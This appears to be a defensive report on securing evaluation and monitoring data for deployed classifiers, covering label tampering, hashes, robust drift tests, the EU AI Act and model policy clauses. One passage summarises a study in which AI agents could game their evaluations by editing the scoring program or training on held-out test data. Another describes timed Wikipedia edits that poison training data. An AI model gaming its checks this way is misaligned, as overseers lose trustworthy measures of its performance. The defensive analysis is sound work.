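Ordinary business records can confirm or contradict a score, but people usually collect them for another purpose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem using reports on self-driving cars. California made companies report how often their test cars left automated mode. Companies tested on different roads, so a low rate did not show that a car was safer than a competitor's. The national crash reports have no matching figures for distance driven, and several reports can describe the same crash.

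The factory has the same problems on a smaller scale. A rise in returned parts from 50 in March to 75 in April is no sign of declining quality if the factory also shipped 50% more parts. It should compare the returned parts made in a given month with all the parts made that month, not with the parts shipped in the month the returns arrive. A new customer with stricter inspectors will return more parts even if their quality hasn't changed. The people who record returns may have reasons to delay or reclassify them, so the factory should know who they are.

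Returns also show only one kind of mistake. Customers may return a defective part that the classifier passed, but a good part that it rejected goes to scrap and never reaches them. Some teams in the focus groups dealt with this by not acting on a small share of their predictions, so they could see what happened in those cases. Other teams couldn't do this because of regulation or the consequences of mistakes. The problem is easier for the factory to solve, because people can measure a random sample of the rejected parts.

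Suppose a factory normally gets 60 returns a month, give or take about eight by chance, and drift lets 200 more defective parts through each month. If customers return one in five of those parts, the 40 extra returns would stand out. If they return only one in fifty, the four extra returns would be too few to distinguish from chance variation. A normal return rate is therefore good evidence against a large decline in the system's performance only if customers return a large enough share of defective parts.

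### When nothing seems to be wrong

Unlike an alarm, a passed check doesn't require anyone to act. People also look less hard for mistakes in results they expected. *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) describes a study of 165 experiments in three biology laboratories. The scientists blamed the way the experiment had been done for 88% of the results that contradicted their expectations, but gave little or no scrutiny to results that fitted them. An analysis of more than 250 psychology papers found a similar bias in the mistakes that remained after checking. More than 90% of the mistakes large enough to change whether a result was statistically significant favoured what the researchers had expected.

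A monitor may raise no alarms because it doesn't work. In Singh's tests, a detector based on maximum mean discrepancy raised hardly any false alarms, but with its default settings it also detected almost none of the drift Singh had introduced. One team in the focus groups discovered after a few months that a filter had been removing a quarter of the team's data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practice, lists fragmented ownership and unclear accountability among the problems in this field.

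Inspectors investigate a good score in the same steps as a bad one, but they have to check different records. The 60 false labels from the concealment attack are all among the 1,840 records scored as correct, so re-examining the errors would find none of them. A random sample of about 90 records from those scored as correct has a 95% chance of including at least one. Relabelling won't reveal images altered to be easy or a filter that removes hard ones. The second source can expose both, and a count of excluded records can expose the filter.

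If these checks are scheduled, they run even when no alarm goes off. The intervals below would suit a factory that scores its classifier once a month.

| When | Check | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| At every scoring | Compare all checking data with the sealed copy and rerun the released model on the release data | Edited files, changed software |
| Every month | Relabel 50 random records from the monitoring sample blind, and count the records that the sampling script left out | False labels, selective sampling |
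| Every three months | Score 500 parts from the second source, measure a sample of rejected parts, and compare returns with production | Hidden decline, altered images |
| Every three months | Feed the monitor a copy of the data with known drift | A detector that doesn't work |
| Every year | Relabel about 570 records | A change in the normal rate of label errors |

An inspector can relabel fifty records a month in about four hours. If an attacker hides a decline with 60 false labels in every monthly sample, the relabelled records have a 78% chance of including at least one false label in a single month and a 99% chance over three months. Inspectors should choose these records only after the labels are final, so that labellers can't predict which ones will be checked.

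## Protecting the checking data and the decision rule

Relabelling finds false records after somebody has planted them. The factory can also make its records harder to falsify and choose a retraining rule whose outcome a few false records cannot change. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reviews attacks on every stage of a machine learning system. It concludes that owners have to combine several measures because attackers can adapt to any single one, and it advises owners to assume that attackers know the defences. The factory needs to hide only its secret keys and the choice of records for the next audit.

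### From the camera to the label

A provenance record describes where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. For a photograph in the monitoring sample, it would include the part number, the camera, the time and the name of everyone who labelled it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American and allied partners, recommends keeping these records in a signed database in which people can add entries but cannot change old ones. The dates would expose an engineer who filled the sample with photographs from before the drift, and the names would show which records to recheck if a labeller turned out to be dishonest. But if a labeller calls a good part defective, the database will show who entered the label without showing that it is false.

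Having several people label each record makes false labels harder to plant. Suppose three people label every part without seeing each other's answers, the majority decides, and honest labellers are wrong 2% of the time. A dishonest labeller succeeds only when at least one of the other two makes a mistake, which happens about 4% of the time (1 − 0.98²). To plant the 41 false labels that trigger retraining, this person would have to cast about 1,000 false votes and would be outvoted on nearly all of them.

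Collecting three labels for each of 2,000 records would take 6,000 labels. The factory can get the same protection with about 4,080 by asking two people first and a third only when they disagree. Voting fails if two of the three labellers collude. It also gives less protection than calculated if labellers tend to make the same mistakes, since people trained with the same instructions may all overlook the same faint scratch. Voting does not protect against altered images, because their labels are correct.

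Berghoff and colleagues recommend checking how reliable the labellers are and inspecting random samples of outside labels. These inspections are more useful if inspectors calculate a separate error rate for each labeller. If five people each label 400 records and one of them plants 41 false labels, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 4%, which could be mistaken for carelessness. But that person's rate rises to about 12%. If inspectors relabel 50 records from each person, they will find about one wrong label from an honest labeller and six from the dishonest one.

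An attacker can keep this figure low by lying about only one kind of part, so the factory should also calculate it separately for each kind. The figure doesn't reveal collusion either. If all five labellers plant eight or nine false labels each, none of them stands out from the others.

### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different code, so the owners can store the hashes of approved files and recalculate them before each check. This reveals later edits to images, labels, thresholds and scripts, unless the attacker can also edit the list of hashes. A *digital signature* protects against that too, because only someone with the secret key can produce one, while anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The NSA guidance advises owners to sign the original data and to have everyone who revises a record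 sign the revision. It recommends signatures for data used to train or adjust models, so a company could follow it exactly and still leave its test sets unsigned.

A hash cannot detect changes made to a record before the hash was calculated. If a labeller marks a scratched part "good" on Monday and the factory hashes the file on Tuesday, every later comparison will match even though the label is false. The same is true of an internet image altered before the factory downloaded it. Berghoff and colleagues warn that even data from a trusted source may have been attacked earlier.

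*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) measured a practical weakness of hashes. Some large training sets are lists of web addresses, and hashes of the original images let users reject any that a site's owner has replaced. But when the researchers re-downloaded a collection of 3.3 million images after five years, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched the original hashes. Even resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. Looser hashes that ignore small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can fool them. A factory can avoid the problem by storing the images itself.

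Someone also has to check the downloaded data against the hashes. Two of the datasets in the study came with hashes, but among the six most popular download programs for each, only one verified them.

### Refreshing a set without letting false records in

A benchmark set becomes less relevant as production changes, even if nobody tampers with it, so the factory has to add new records. Each refresh gives an attacker another chance to plant false records before the program hashes them.

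The web-scale study examined this using Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles twice a month. An attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when the copying program will reach an article, and can edit the article just before then. The copy keeps the edit even if volunteers undo it minutes later. The researchers cautiously estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles if nothing else had stopped the attacker.

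"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes two ways to keep malicious edits out of the copies of Wikipedia used as training data. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them, given that editors take 2.5 hours on average to discover vandalism. It could also hold each copy back and include the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Holding it for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The NSA guidance recommends both but cautions that they depend on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit, and some edits affect a model without looking wrong to people.

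The factory could hold new benchmark records for a month while inspectors check them. The wait would do little harm to a benchmark set, but it would defeat the purpose of a monitoring sample. The factory could also replace only 200 of the 2,000 benchmark records at a time, which would limit how many false records a refresh could add and make them easier to find. If 41 of the 200 new records had false labels, inspectors would need to relabel only 13 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 145 if the 41 could be anywhere in the full set.

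### Separate access and the sealed copy

Once the labels are final, any change to a record should require a second person's approval, including necessary corrections such as those made when a customer tightens a tolerance. The factory should also divide access so that no one can make matching changes in two places, as its database administrator currently can with images and predictions. These controls stop a single insider from editing stored records, but they don't stop two insiders who cooperate, or a labeller who enters false answers in the course of the job.

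Restricting who can read the classifier's predictions mainly helps stop an attacker from hiding a decline in its performance. An attacker who changes labels at random, without seeing the predictions, can cause a false alarm but can hardly hide a decline.

Someone outside the machine learning team, such as the quality manager, should hold the sealed copy on storage that the team and its administrators cannot write to. With this copy, the owners can see what changed in a file and restore it, whereas a hash mismatch shows only that the file has changed. The factory should copy images and predictions as soon as the camera and the classifier produce them, and labels as soon as they are final, to limit the time an attacker has to alter a record before it is copied.

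Like a hash, the copy preserves any errors that were already there. Berghoff and colleagues note that signed documentation can later prove that no one tampered with the data only if the inspector also gets at least a sample of the original data. In this factory, the originals are the parts. If the factory kept a random 145 parts locked away until the next check, inspectors could compare each one with its photograph and label.

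### Locking the scorer

The scorer should run from an approved copy on a machine that labellers and model developers can't change. Its log should contain the hash of every input file, the software versions, the number of records used and left out, and the result, so that someone else can repeat the calculation. These measures stop people from changing how the score is calculated or quietly dropping records, but the scorer will still count false labels as true. If the scorer is a language model that somebody poisoned during training, the approved copy will be poisoned too.

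In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested what happens when owners lock only part of a check. They gave AI agents three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small photographs and judging the sentiment of sentences. An agent could cheat by changing the scoring program or by letting its model learn from the held-out test data. A scripted attacker tried both methods in 120 episodes per setting with each of two language models.

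| What the researchers locked | Changing the scorer worked | Using the test data worked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | In every episode | In every episode |
| Only the scorer | Never | In every episode |
| Only the test data | In every episode | Never |
| Both | Never | Never |

The script always made the same moves, so these results don't measure how often real attackers would succeed. They do show that locking one part did not protect the other. The factory would have a similar gap if it locked its scorer but left the labels open to edits. The lock on the test data was also incomplete, because it could miss files opened by other programs that the agent started.

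Locking both the scorer and the data added about 2% to the median running time when the agent made no changes. When agents worked on the tasks in their own way, locking the scorer added about 25 to 31%, whether or not the data was also locked, because these agents triggered more scoring runs. In honest runs with nothing locked, the reported score differed from a trusted calculation in 11 of 240 episodes, so a mismatch alone does not prove tampering.

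### A test set from another source

An independently sourced test set can expose false data planted before the data was first hashed. The quality department's 500 parts serve this purpose as long as their camera, labellers, selection and storage are separate from the main sample's. If the same outside firm labels both sets, it can falsify both. Even independent sets will contain the same errors if everyone shares the same misunderstanding of what counts as a defect.

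A small second set cannot reveal small differences. With 500 parts, its score has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so a two-point gap from the main sample could be due to chance. Combining three months of results lowers the standard error to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. This kind of work helps the factory more than training its classifier to resist altered images, which greatly reduced accuracy in the tests described earlier.

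### A retraining rule that allows for false records

Some false records may still get through, so the retraining rule should leave room for them. Suppose an attacker can replace or relabel at most k of the n records in a check. Each change raises or lowers the number of correct answers by no more than one, so

|measured accuracy − accuracy on the unaltered records| ≤ k/n

For the factory, with k = 20 and n = 2,000, the error is at most one percentage point. The single threshold of 92% becomes two:

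| Measured accuracy | Correct answers | What the unaltered records would show | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 91% | 1,819 or fewer | At most 1,839, a failed check | Retrain at once |
| 91% to just under 93% | 1,820 to 1,859 | Could be a pass or a failure | Relabel first |
| 93% or more | 1,860 or more | At least 1,840, a passed check | Keep the model without inquiry |

The false alarm attack with 41 labels left 1,839 correct answers, and the concealment attack with 60 left 1,840. Both scores would now lead to relabelling. An attacker would need 61 false labels to force immediate retraining of the stable classifier, or 80 to get the degraded one past the check without relabelling. But 21 false labels are now enough to cause the inspectors unnecessary work. The comparison with the sealed copy should still come first, even when the score is below 91%.

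The rule's main drawback is delay. Relabelling about 570 records, which estimates the effect of false labels to within about half a point, takes roughly 48 hours of work, or a little over a week for one inspector. The worst case in the middle range is a measured score of 91% with 20 hidden errors, so the true score is 90%. If the factory sorts 10,000 parts a month, that is 400 more wrongly sorted parts a month than at 94%, or about 90 for each week of delay. A needless retraining costs as much as 1,000 wrongly sorted parts in this example, so avoiding one makes up for about eleven weeks of delay at this rate.

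Suppose gradual drift lowers accuracy by half a point every month from 94%. Leaving chance aside, the old rule would trigger retraining in the fifth month, at 91.5%. The new rule would call for relabelling in the third, fourth and fifth months and trigger retraining about a week later than the old rule. The factory would spend about 140 hours on inspections. Without an attack or drift, accuracy on a fresh sample would fall below 93% by chance in about 3% of checks, or roughly once every three years with monthly checks. A lender that waits years for correct labels can't settle a doubtful score this way and would need another safeguard in the meantime, such as having people review more of the decisions.

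Judging the cause of a decline from its speed would save the inspectors time, but it can confuse drift with an attack. The NSA guidance suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. However, metal from a new supplier can lower accuracy overnight, and an attacker who changes 30 labels a month can make a stable classifier look as if it is slowly declining.

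The rule protects the factory only if k is realistic, and sampling alone can hardly establish that. If inspectors relabelled 265 records and found no false labels, they could be 95% confident that the set contained no more than 20. But if 1% of labels are naturally wrong, even an untouched set would pass this test only about 6% of the time. Limits on what each person can do are a better basis for choosing k. Suppose the factory uses the voting system and suspends any labeller who loses 50 votes in a month. A dishonest labeller could get only about two false labels through before being suspended, while an honest one who labels 800 records would lose about 16 votes. An administrator who can rewrite the whole store could exceed any small k, so the factory needs the sealed copy before it can rely on the rule.

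The size of the allowance also depends on what the factory compares:

- **Groups.** All 20 false labels could be among one machine's 100 records, where they would shift the score by 20 points. An alarm for a single machine should therefore always lead to relabelling before retraining.
- **Earlier scores.** If an attacker can also alter the records behind the release score, the two possible errors add up.
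- **Candidate models.** Each false label can change the gap between two models by two answers, so with k = 20 the leading model needs a lead of more than 40.

The k/n limit covers only replaced and relabelled records, so the factory should fix the total at 2,000 and reject the set if any records are missing or added.

### Tests that tolerate corrupted records

Drift detectors that compare two windows can also allow for false records. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, start from the permutation test described earlier, which raises an alarm when the measured difference, T, exceeds a limit, q, that random mixing of the windows seldom exceeds. Their version raises an alarm only when

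T > q + 2rΔ

where r is the largest number of records that an attacker can have corrupted and Δ is the most that one record can change the result. The factor of 2 is there because the attacker could raise T by rΔ and lower q by the same amount.

In the example with dark photographs, each window had 1,000 photographs, so Δ is 0.1 percentage points. An allowance for 20 false photographs raises the limit from about 5.5 points to 9.5. The real change from 30% to 40% would still set off the alarm, but barely. An attacker who wants an even chance of causing a false alarm would have to swap about 90 photographs instead of 52. But about five swaps would now be enough to hide the real change, down from 45. The allowance controls false alarms, but using it alone would make it easier for an attacker to hide a real change.

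Larger windows solve much of this problem, provided the attacker still can't alter more than 20 photographs. With 10,000 photographs in each window, the ordinary limit is 1.7 points and the allowance is 0.4. The factory could then add the allowance to the limit and raise an alarm above 2.1 points, and subtract it from the limit and investigate anything between 1.3 and 2.1. It would have to investigate in about 5% of weeks without any change.

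Schrab and Kim tried their test on two sets of 2,000 artificial records. The ordinary version raised an alarm in every run once some records were corrupted. The tolerant version, set to withstand 200, 500 or 800 corrupted records, kept the false alarm rate at or below 5% up to the chosen number. It sometimes began to raise alarms only well beyond that number, because it allows for the worst possible corruption and the simulated attacks were milder.

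The guarantee requires the owner to choose r in advance. It also assumes that the honest records are *exchangeable* when nothing has changed, meaning that shuffling them would not change their statistical pattern. Parts from the same batch of metal resemble each other, so a factory that treated them as separate records could still get too many false alarms. Comparing whole batches would fit the assumption better but leave fewer records.

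A factory may prefer to check the evidence after every part instead of once a month. If it repeated an ordinary test each time, false alarms would accumulate. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, instead measure the evidence of a decline with a running product. A classifier with 89% accuracy is 0.11 ÷ 0.06, or about 1.8, times as likely to make a mistake as one with 94% accuracy, so each mistake multiplies the product by 1.8. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.89 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.95. If accuracy stays at 94%, the product has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. To tolerate false records, Saha and Ramdas limit how much any single record can change the product.

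Here too the owner must decide in advance what share of the data may be corrupt. This share must be less than half the difference between the two states, here 2.5%, or 50 records in 2,000. Otherwise, an attacker could make a stable classifier and a degraded one look the same. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that, for one standard type of corruption, tests with limited factors still work against an attacker who sees all the data before corrupting any of it, if the tests' designers allow for twice the share.

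Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, point out that a limit on the share of corrupted records at every step does not cover a burst, such as a labeller falsifying 20 records in one afternoon. Their method calculates how many corrupted records a comparison of two models can withstand, and it needs no limit set in advance.

Suppose the factory compares a new classifier with the old one on 2,000 records. Only the new one is right on 140 of them and only the old one on 40. Let W be 1 when only the new classifier is right, 0 when only the old one is, and ½ otherwise. The method multiplies

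K = ∏(1 + λ(W − ½))

over all records, where λ is a number between 0 and 2 that the factory chooses beforehand. One altered record can multiply K by at most (2 + λ)/(2 − λ), so the comparison can withstand

B = ln(αK) ÷ ln((2 + λ)/(2 − λ))

altered records, rounded down, where α is the accepted risk of error. With λ = 0.4 and α = 5%, B is 33. The factory can then state that the new classifier is better unless somebody altered more than 33 records, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Reversing the order of the two scores would take 51 false labels, and the certified number is lower because it also allows for chance. If the factory had trained 27 candidates and picked the best on the same records, B would fall to 25.

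The calculation gives a higher number, 74, for forged records that an attacker adds without seeing the honest results. Khosravi and Huo prove that this figure is not safe against someone who alters results after seeing them, as an insider could. They confirmed this by replaying votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two language models' answers. When an attacker reversed 100 votes, the version for forged votes certified a false ranking every time, while the version for altered votes did so in 1% of replays. A test that assumed a fixed share of corruption at each step also failed every time.

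On the real votes, rankings of clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, or half as many altered ones. Results were much weaker on benchmarks with fixed questions. On five such benchmarks that developers use to compare leading models, Khosravi and Huo could not certify which of the top two models was better when they tested all pairs together, and no claim about the top five models withstood more than seven altered questions.

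## What a security policy should require

Hashes, sealed copies and second test sets protect a factory only if somebody has the job of using them, and a security policy assigns that job. A policy based on current laws and guidance would probably have gaps, because most of these barely cover attacks on the data used to check a deployed model.

### What the rules and guidance cover

The most detailed legal duties are in the EU's AI Act, which has its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The current wording of the three relevant articles is in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 10* and *Chapter IX* (which contains Article 72) and the European Commission's *Article 15*. Three security publications discussed earlier give voluntary guidance.

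| Text | Decisive words or advice | Treatment of checking data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | "training, validation and testing data sets" | Names validation and test data, but requires quality and does not mention attacks |
| AI Act, Article 15 | "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set" | Not in the list of targets, though a general duty of resilience may cover them |
| AI Act, Article 72 | "collect, document and analyse relevant data" | Requires monitoring data but not their protection |
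| NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) | "testing data" | Uses the term for live inputs and has no category for stored test records |
| The NSA's guidance on data security (2025) | Signatures for data used to train or adjust a model | Omitted from the advice on signing, though owners can apply the same methods to them |
| MITRE's ATLAS, entry AML.T0031 | Adversarial inputs that make owners lose confidence in a model | Omitted |

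Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering false labels. It requires data sets to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", and a recital adds "including the labels". A planted label is an error, so a provider that ignored label tampering would find it hard to argue that it had met this standard. But the Act defines testing data as data used to confirm a system's performance "before its placing on the market or putting into service", which excludes a monitoring sample collected after release.

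Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. An intruder who breaks into the file server with the test labels probably counts, especially since a recital published by the Future of Life Institute also mentions attacks on a system's digital assets and the underlying infrastructure. A contracted labeller or an engineer with a valid login is harder to call an unauthorised third party. A concealment attack also leaves the system's performance unchanged and affects only what the owners know about it. A provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so an inflated test score could also mislead its customers.

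Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to gather data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, from its users or from other sources, and to use them to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The article does not cover who may alter those data. The European Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The template would be a good place to add a rule on who may alter the data.

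Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delayed Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act. The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. The old dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). One reason for the delay, according to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, is that the technical standards providers need are late.

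The postponement does not mention the chapter that contains Article 72. Another law firm's summary, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so Article 72 appears to apply already. It probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start later, and so do the requirements that the monitoring has to verify.

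These articles may never apply to the factory's classifier. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A classifier that checks decorative trim for scratches is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, while one that makes the final check on parts for a medical device could be. Cooley adds that most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which has its own EU regulation. A factory that wants protection for its checking data will usually have to write its own rules.

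A security policy should begin by defining its terms, because some texts use "test data" to mean live inputs. The NIST taxonomy does this, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, refers to a model's "input (test) data".

### Published policy frameworks

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the published frameworks to covering attacks on benchmark and validation data. It assigns security tasks to eight roles, from the business manager who sets the policy to an engineer who handles incidents. It warns that attackers can exploit a model's decline through "slow, deliberate data distribution shifts", and recommends several overlapping drift detectors, secure baselines and controlled retraining. Owners should also keep earlier versions of the model so that they can revert to one.

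One weakness in the division of work is that the data scientist both trains and validates the model. The framework's worked example, a system that detects pedestrians, also leaves the test set out of its data inventory, which lists raw images, the features computed from them and automatically generated labels. The team rated tampering as highly likely for incoming images and moderately likely for the three data stores. One of the example's controls limits who can see the model's settings and training data. A company that copied the example would have to add the test set, its labels and the scorer.

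Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, focus mainly on hidden changes to the most advanced AI models. They define integrity as covering a model's parameters, its training data and the infrastructure used to train and run it. By "data auditing" they mean checks on training data, with records of which data a developer used and where the data came from. They consider sabotage that makes a model less capable "relatively straightforward to detect" with benchmarks and performance monitoring. This is true only if the benchmark data are genuine, because an attacker who degraded a model and also altered its test set could pass those checks. The records they describe would be just as useful for test data.

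*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a translation of a German catalogue from 2021, is a good model for organising a policy. Assessors first decide how much protection an application needs, then analyse its risks, set criteria and choose measures. They assess changes during operation separately for fairness, transparency and reliability, under the heading "control of dynamics". A company that used this order would decide how much harm a wrong verdict could do before it decided how many inspectors to hire.

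### Model clauses

These seven clauses are written for a company like the factory. Their numbers are examples and should change with the cost of errors and retraining.

> 1. "Checking data" means every record, label, setting and program that the company uses to judge a deployed model, including stored scores, thresholds and reference windows. The quality manager owns the checking data and keeps a list of everyone who can change it.

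A security policy should name an owner for the test set, because otherwise each department can assume that another one is auditing it. The owner needs the power to refuse a change and to stop a retraining, since someone who can only report a suspicious score won't prevent the damage. The policy should cover stored scores as well as labels, because one edit to a stored score can have the same effect as dozens of false labels.

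> 2. Nobody who trains a model, or whose pay depends on its score, may change its benchmark or validation data, choose the monitoring sample or hold the sealed copy. Two people must approve any change to a final label or a threshold.

Developers should be able to propose corrections to labels, since they may know the data best and find many of the errors. But they mostly look at records where the model lost points, and correcting only those inflates the score. Whoever approves their corrections should therefore have a random sample of the other records relabelled. A company with only two engineers can't separate these jobs internally, but it could pay an outside inspector to hold the copy and relabel the sample.

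> 3. Before the company retrains or releases a model because of a score, someone outside the model team confirms the score on records from a second source. If confirmation will take more than two weeks, people review the model's riskiest decisions in the meantime.

The second source can expose false data that the sealed copy would miss. It also protects the choice between two models. In the earlier example, 51 false labels made a classifier with 89% accuracy appear better than one with 94%. On 500 untouched parts, the better classifier should lead by about 25 correct classifications, with a standard error of about 7, so the factory would very probably notice the reversal. The time limit is for companies that learn the correct answers late, such as lenders, which can't leave a doubtful model unsupervised until their borrowers have repaid.

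> 4. Software may start at most two retrainings a year without a person's approval and may never deploy the new model by itself. The owner may approve further retrainings after an investigation.

If a needless retraining does as much harm as 1,000 wrongly sorted parts, as assumed earlier, this clause limits the yearly loss from automatic retraining to the equivalent of 2,000 parts. Without exceptions to the limit, attackers could use it up with two false alarms and leave the factory unable to respond to real drift. The owner can therefore approve retraining beyond the limit.

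A team that can retrain at almost no cost may lose more from this limit than from false alarms, so it could raise or remove the limit. It should still keep the ban on automatic release, because a model trained on false labels can harm customers only after it is deployed.

On a fixed schedule, even when every score is good, inspectors should relabel a random sample of records and test the drift monitor by feeding it data with known drift. Someone other than the labellers should draw the sample after the labels are final.

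People usually investigate bad scores but rarely good ones, so a concealment attack can continue until someone checks. Scheduled checks are easy to cut from a budget because most of them find nothing. Cancelling one should need the same two approvals as changing a threshold. Otherwise, a manager who wanted to hide a decline in performance could cancel the checks and say it was to save money.

> 6. The company keeps every version of the benchmark and validation data, scorer, thresholds and released models for at least two years, with a record of who made each change.

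A security policy should require the company to keep old versions of its test data, so that an investigator can recompute an earlier verdict and find out when it stopped being correct. The company should keep them for longer than the slowest evidence takes to arrive. If a part can fail in a customer's machine six months after delivery, a company that deletes its test data after three months may be unable to investigate the first complaint.

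Privacy law can limit how long a company may keep the records. Under Article 4a of the amended AI Act, a provider may sometimes use especially sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find and correct bias in a high-risk system. It must delete those data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. A hospital that used patients' data this way would have to delete them and could keep only the scores, the number of records and a description of how it selected them. It could still show its conclusion, but nobody could relabel the records.

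> 7. Anyone who suspects tampering tells the owner or the head of security, who stops all retraining and model releases the same day and saves the suspect files and logs. The company restores the last trustworthy version of the data, scores the model again and reviews every decision that relied on later versions. It rolls back the model only if the tampering affected how the model was trained or selected.

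Restoring the data and rolling back the model are separate decisions. If a false alarm led the factory to replace a stable classifier with one trained on false labels, it should go back to the old classifier. If somebody hid real drift, rolling back would not help, and the factory should retrain on clean data. In both cases, it also has to reconsider the decisions it based on the false score. It may have shipped parts that need another inspection, or rejected a new model that was better than the old one.

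A false report of tampering could block a retraining that the factory needs. During a two-week stop on retraining, a model with 89% accuracy would missort about 230 more parts than one with 94%. The stop should end after two weeks unless a second manager extends it. The company should also restore an old version once a year as a drill, since it may otherwise discover during an attack that its backups don't work.

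### Which systems justify the cost

Many companies may never face a deliberate attack on their models. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most of them should not pay for models that resist adversarial inputs. A robust model makes more ordinary mistakes, and the company pays for these every day, whether or not anyone attacks. If an ordinary mistake and a successful attack cost the same, the two kinds of model break even when

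pA = z

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A the accuracy of the ordinary model and z the accuracy lost through robust training. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

Robust training often lowers accuracy by much more than that. In the tests by Tao and colleagues described earlier, one common method lowered it from 94.4% to 84.1%. By this formula, that method would be worth using only if at least about 11% of inputs were attacks. The formula also leaves out the computation needed for robust training, which Raff and colleagues estimate can be 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. The result changes if attacks are more expensive than ordinary mistakes. For example, a bank can recover some of the money from a borrower it misjudged, but usually not from a fraudster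 who has moved it abroad.

Raff and colleagues consider data poisoning too unlikely to concern an average company. They base this on their own judgement and on eight published cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS list. They found no examples of poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge of the victim's model. They also point out that attackers prefer easier methods. Someone who could alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record.

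This last argument applies well to checking data. An engineer who wants the factory to keep a bad classifier may not bother to falsify 60 labels if anyone can edit the results spreadsheet. The factory should therefore lock the spreadsheet before it defends against subtly altered images.

The rest of the argument is weaker here. Raff and colleagues doubt that an attacker would bother to change large amounts of data, but 41 false labels were enough to trigger retraining in the factory. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring either, because such tampering is easy to miss.

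The measures they recommend instead of robust models are close to those in these clauses. They advise companies to sign each record together with its label, have several people label it, and return to an earlier version of the data after an attack. They also recommend comparing a random sample of predictions with carefully made labels, "in any situation regardless of concern for adversarial attack". Their case against expensive changes to the model therefore supports a policy that relies on controlling access and inspecting records.

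Most of these clauses together require only some storage and a few days of work a year: naming an owner, keeping old versions, requiring a person's approval before release and preparing for incidents. Any company that relies on a model's score should be able to manage that. Separating training from checking is harder in a small team, and the second source and the scheduled checks take up inspectors' time regularly.

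For the factory, the schedule proposed earlier takes about 265 hours a year at five minutes per record: 50 hours for the monthly samples, 167 for the quarterly tests of 500 parts and 48 for the yearly relabelling. At an assumed $60 an hour, this costs about $16,000. If the checks revealed a hidden decline to 89% after three months, and it would otherwise have lasted a year, they would prevent nine months of extra mistakes, or 4,500 wrongly sorted parts.

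| Cost of one wrongly sorted part | Loss prevented | Yearly chance of a hidden decline at which the checks pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $22,500 | 70% |
| $50 | $225,000 | 7% |
| $1,000 | $4.5 million | 0.4% |

The last column covers hidden declines from any cause, including careless labelling, a badly chosen filter or a monitor that doesn't work. The checks may therefore be worth paying for even if a factory thinks an attack is very unlikely. At $5 a part they are hard to justify, unless one bad delivery could also lose the factory a customer.

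The full set of clauses is justified mainly where mistakes do serious harm and people discover them late, as in lending, medical diagnosis, fraud detection and the inspection of parts that can injure someone. Raff and colleagues single out governments, banks and companies that supply models to others as the most likely targets of attacks on machine learning. Suppliers have an added reason for care because one false score can mislead all their customers. The full set is also easier to justify when a model retrains automatically on the labels used to check it, when an outside firm supplies those labels, or when somebody's bonus or contract depends on the score.

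A company that uses a model to sort its own documents, and whose staff see and correct each mistake, can manage with the clauses that take little work and a small sample once a year. The factory with $5 parts could choose a middle option and drop only the quarterly tests of 500 parts. That would cut the work to about 98 hours a year, and the checks would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a hidden decline were at least 26%. The factory would probably still find false labels within a few months, but it would be unlikely to notice images that somebody had altered to make them easy for the model.
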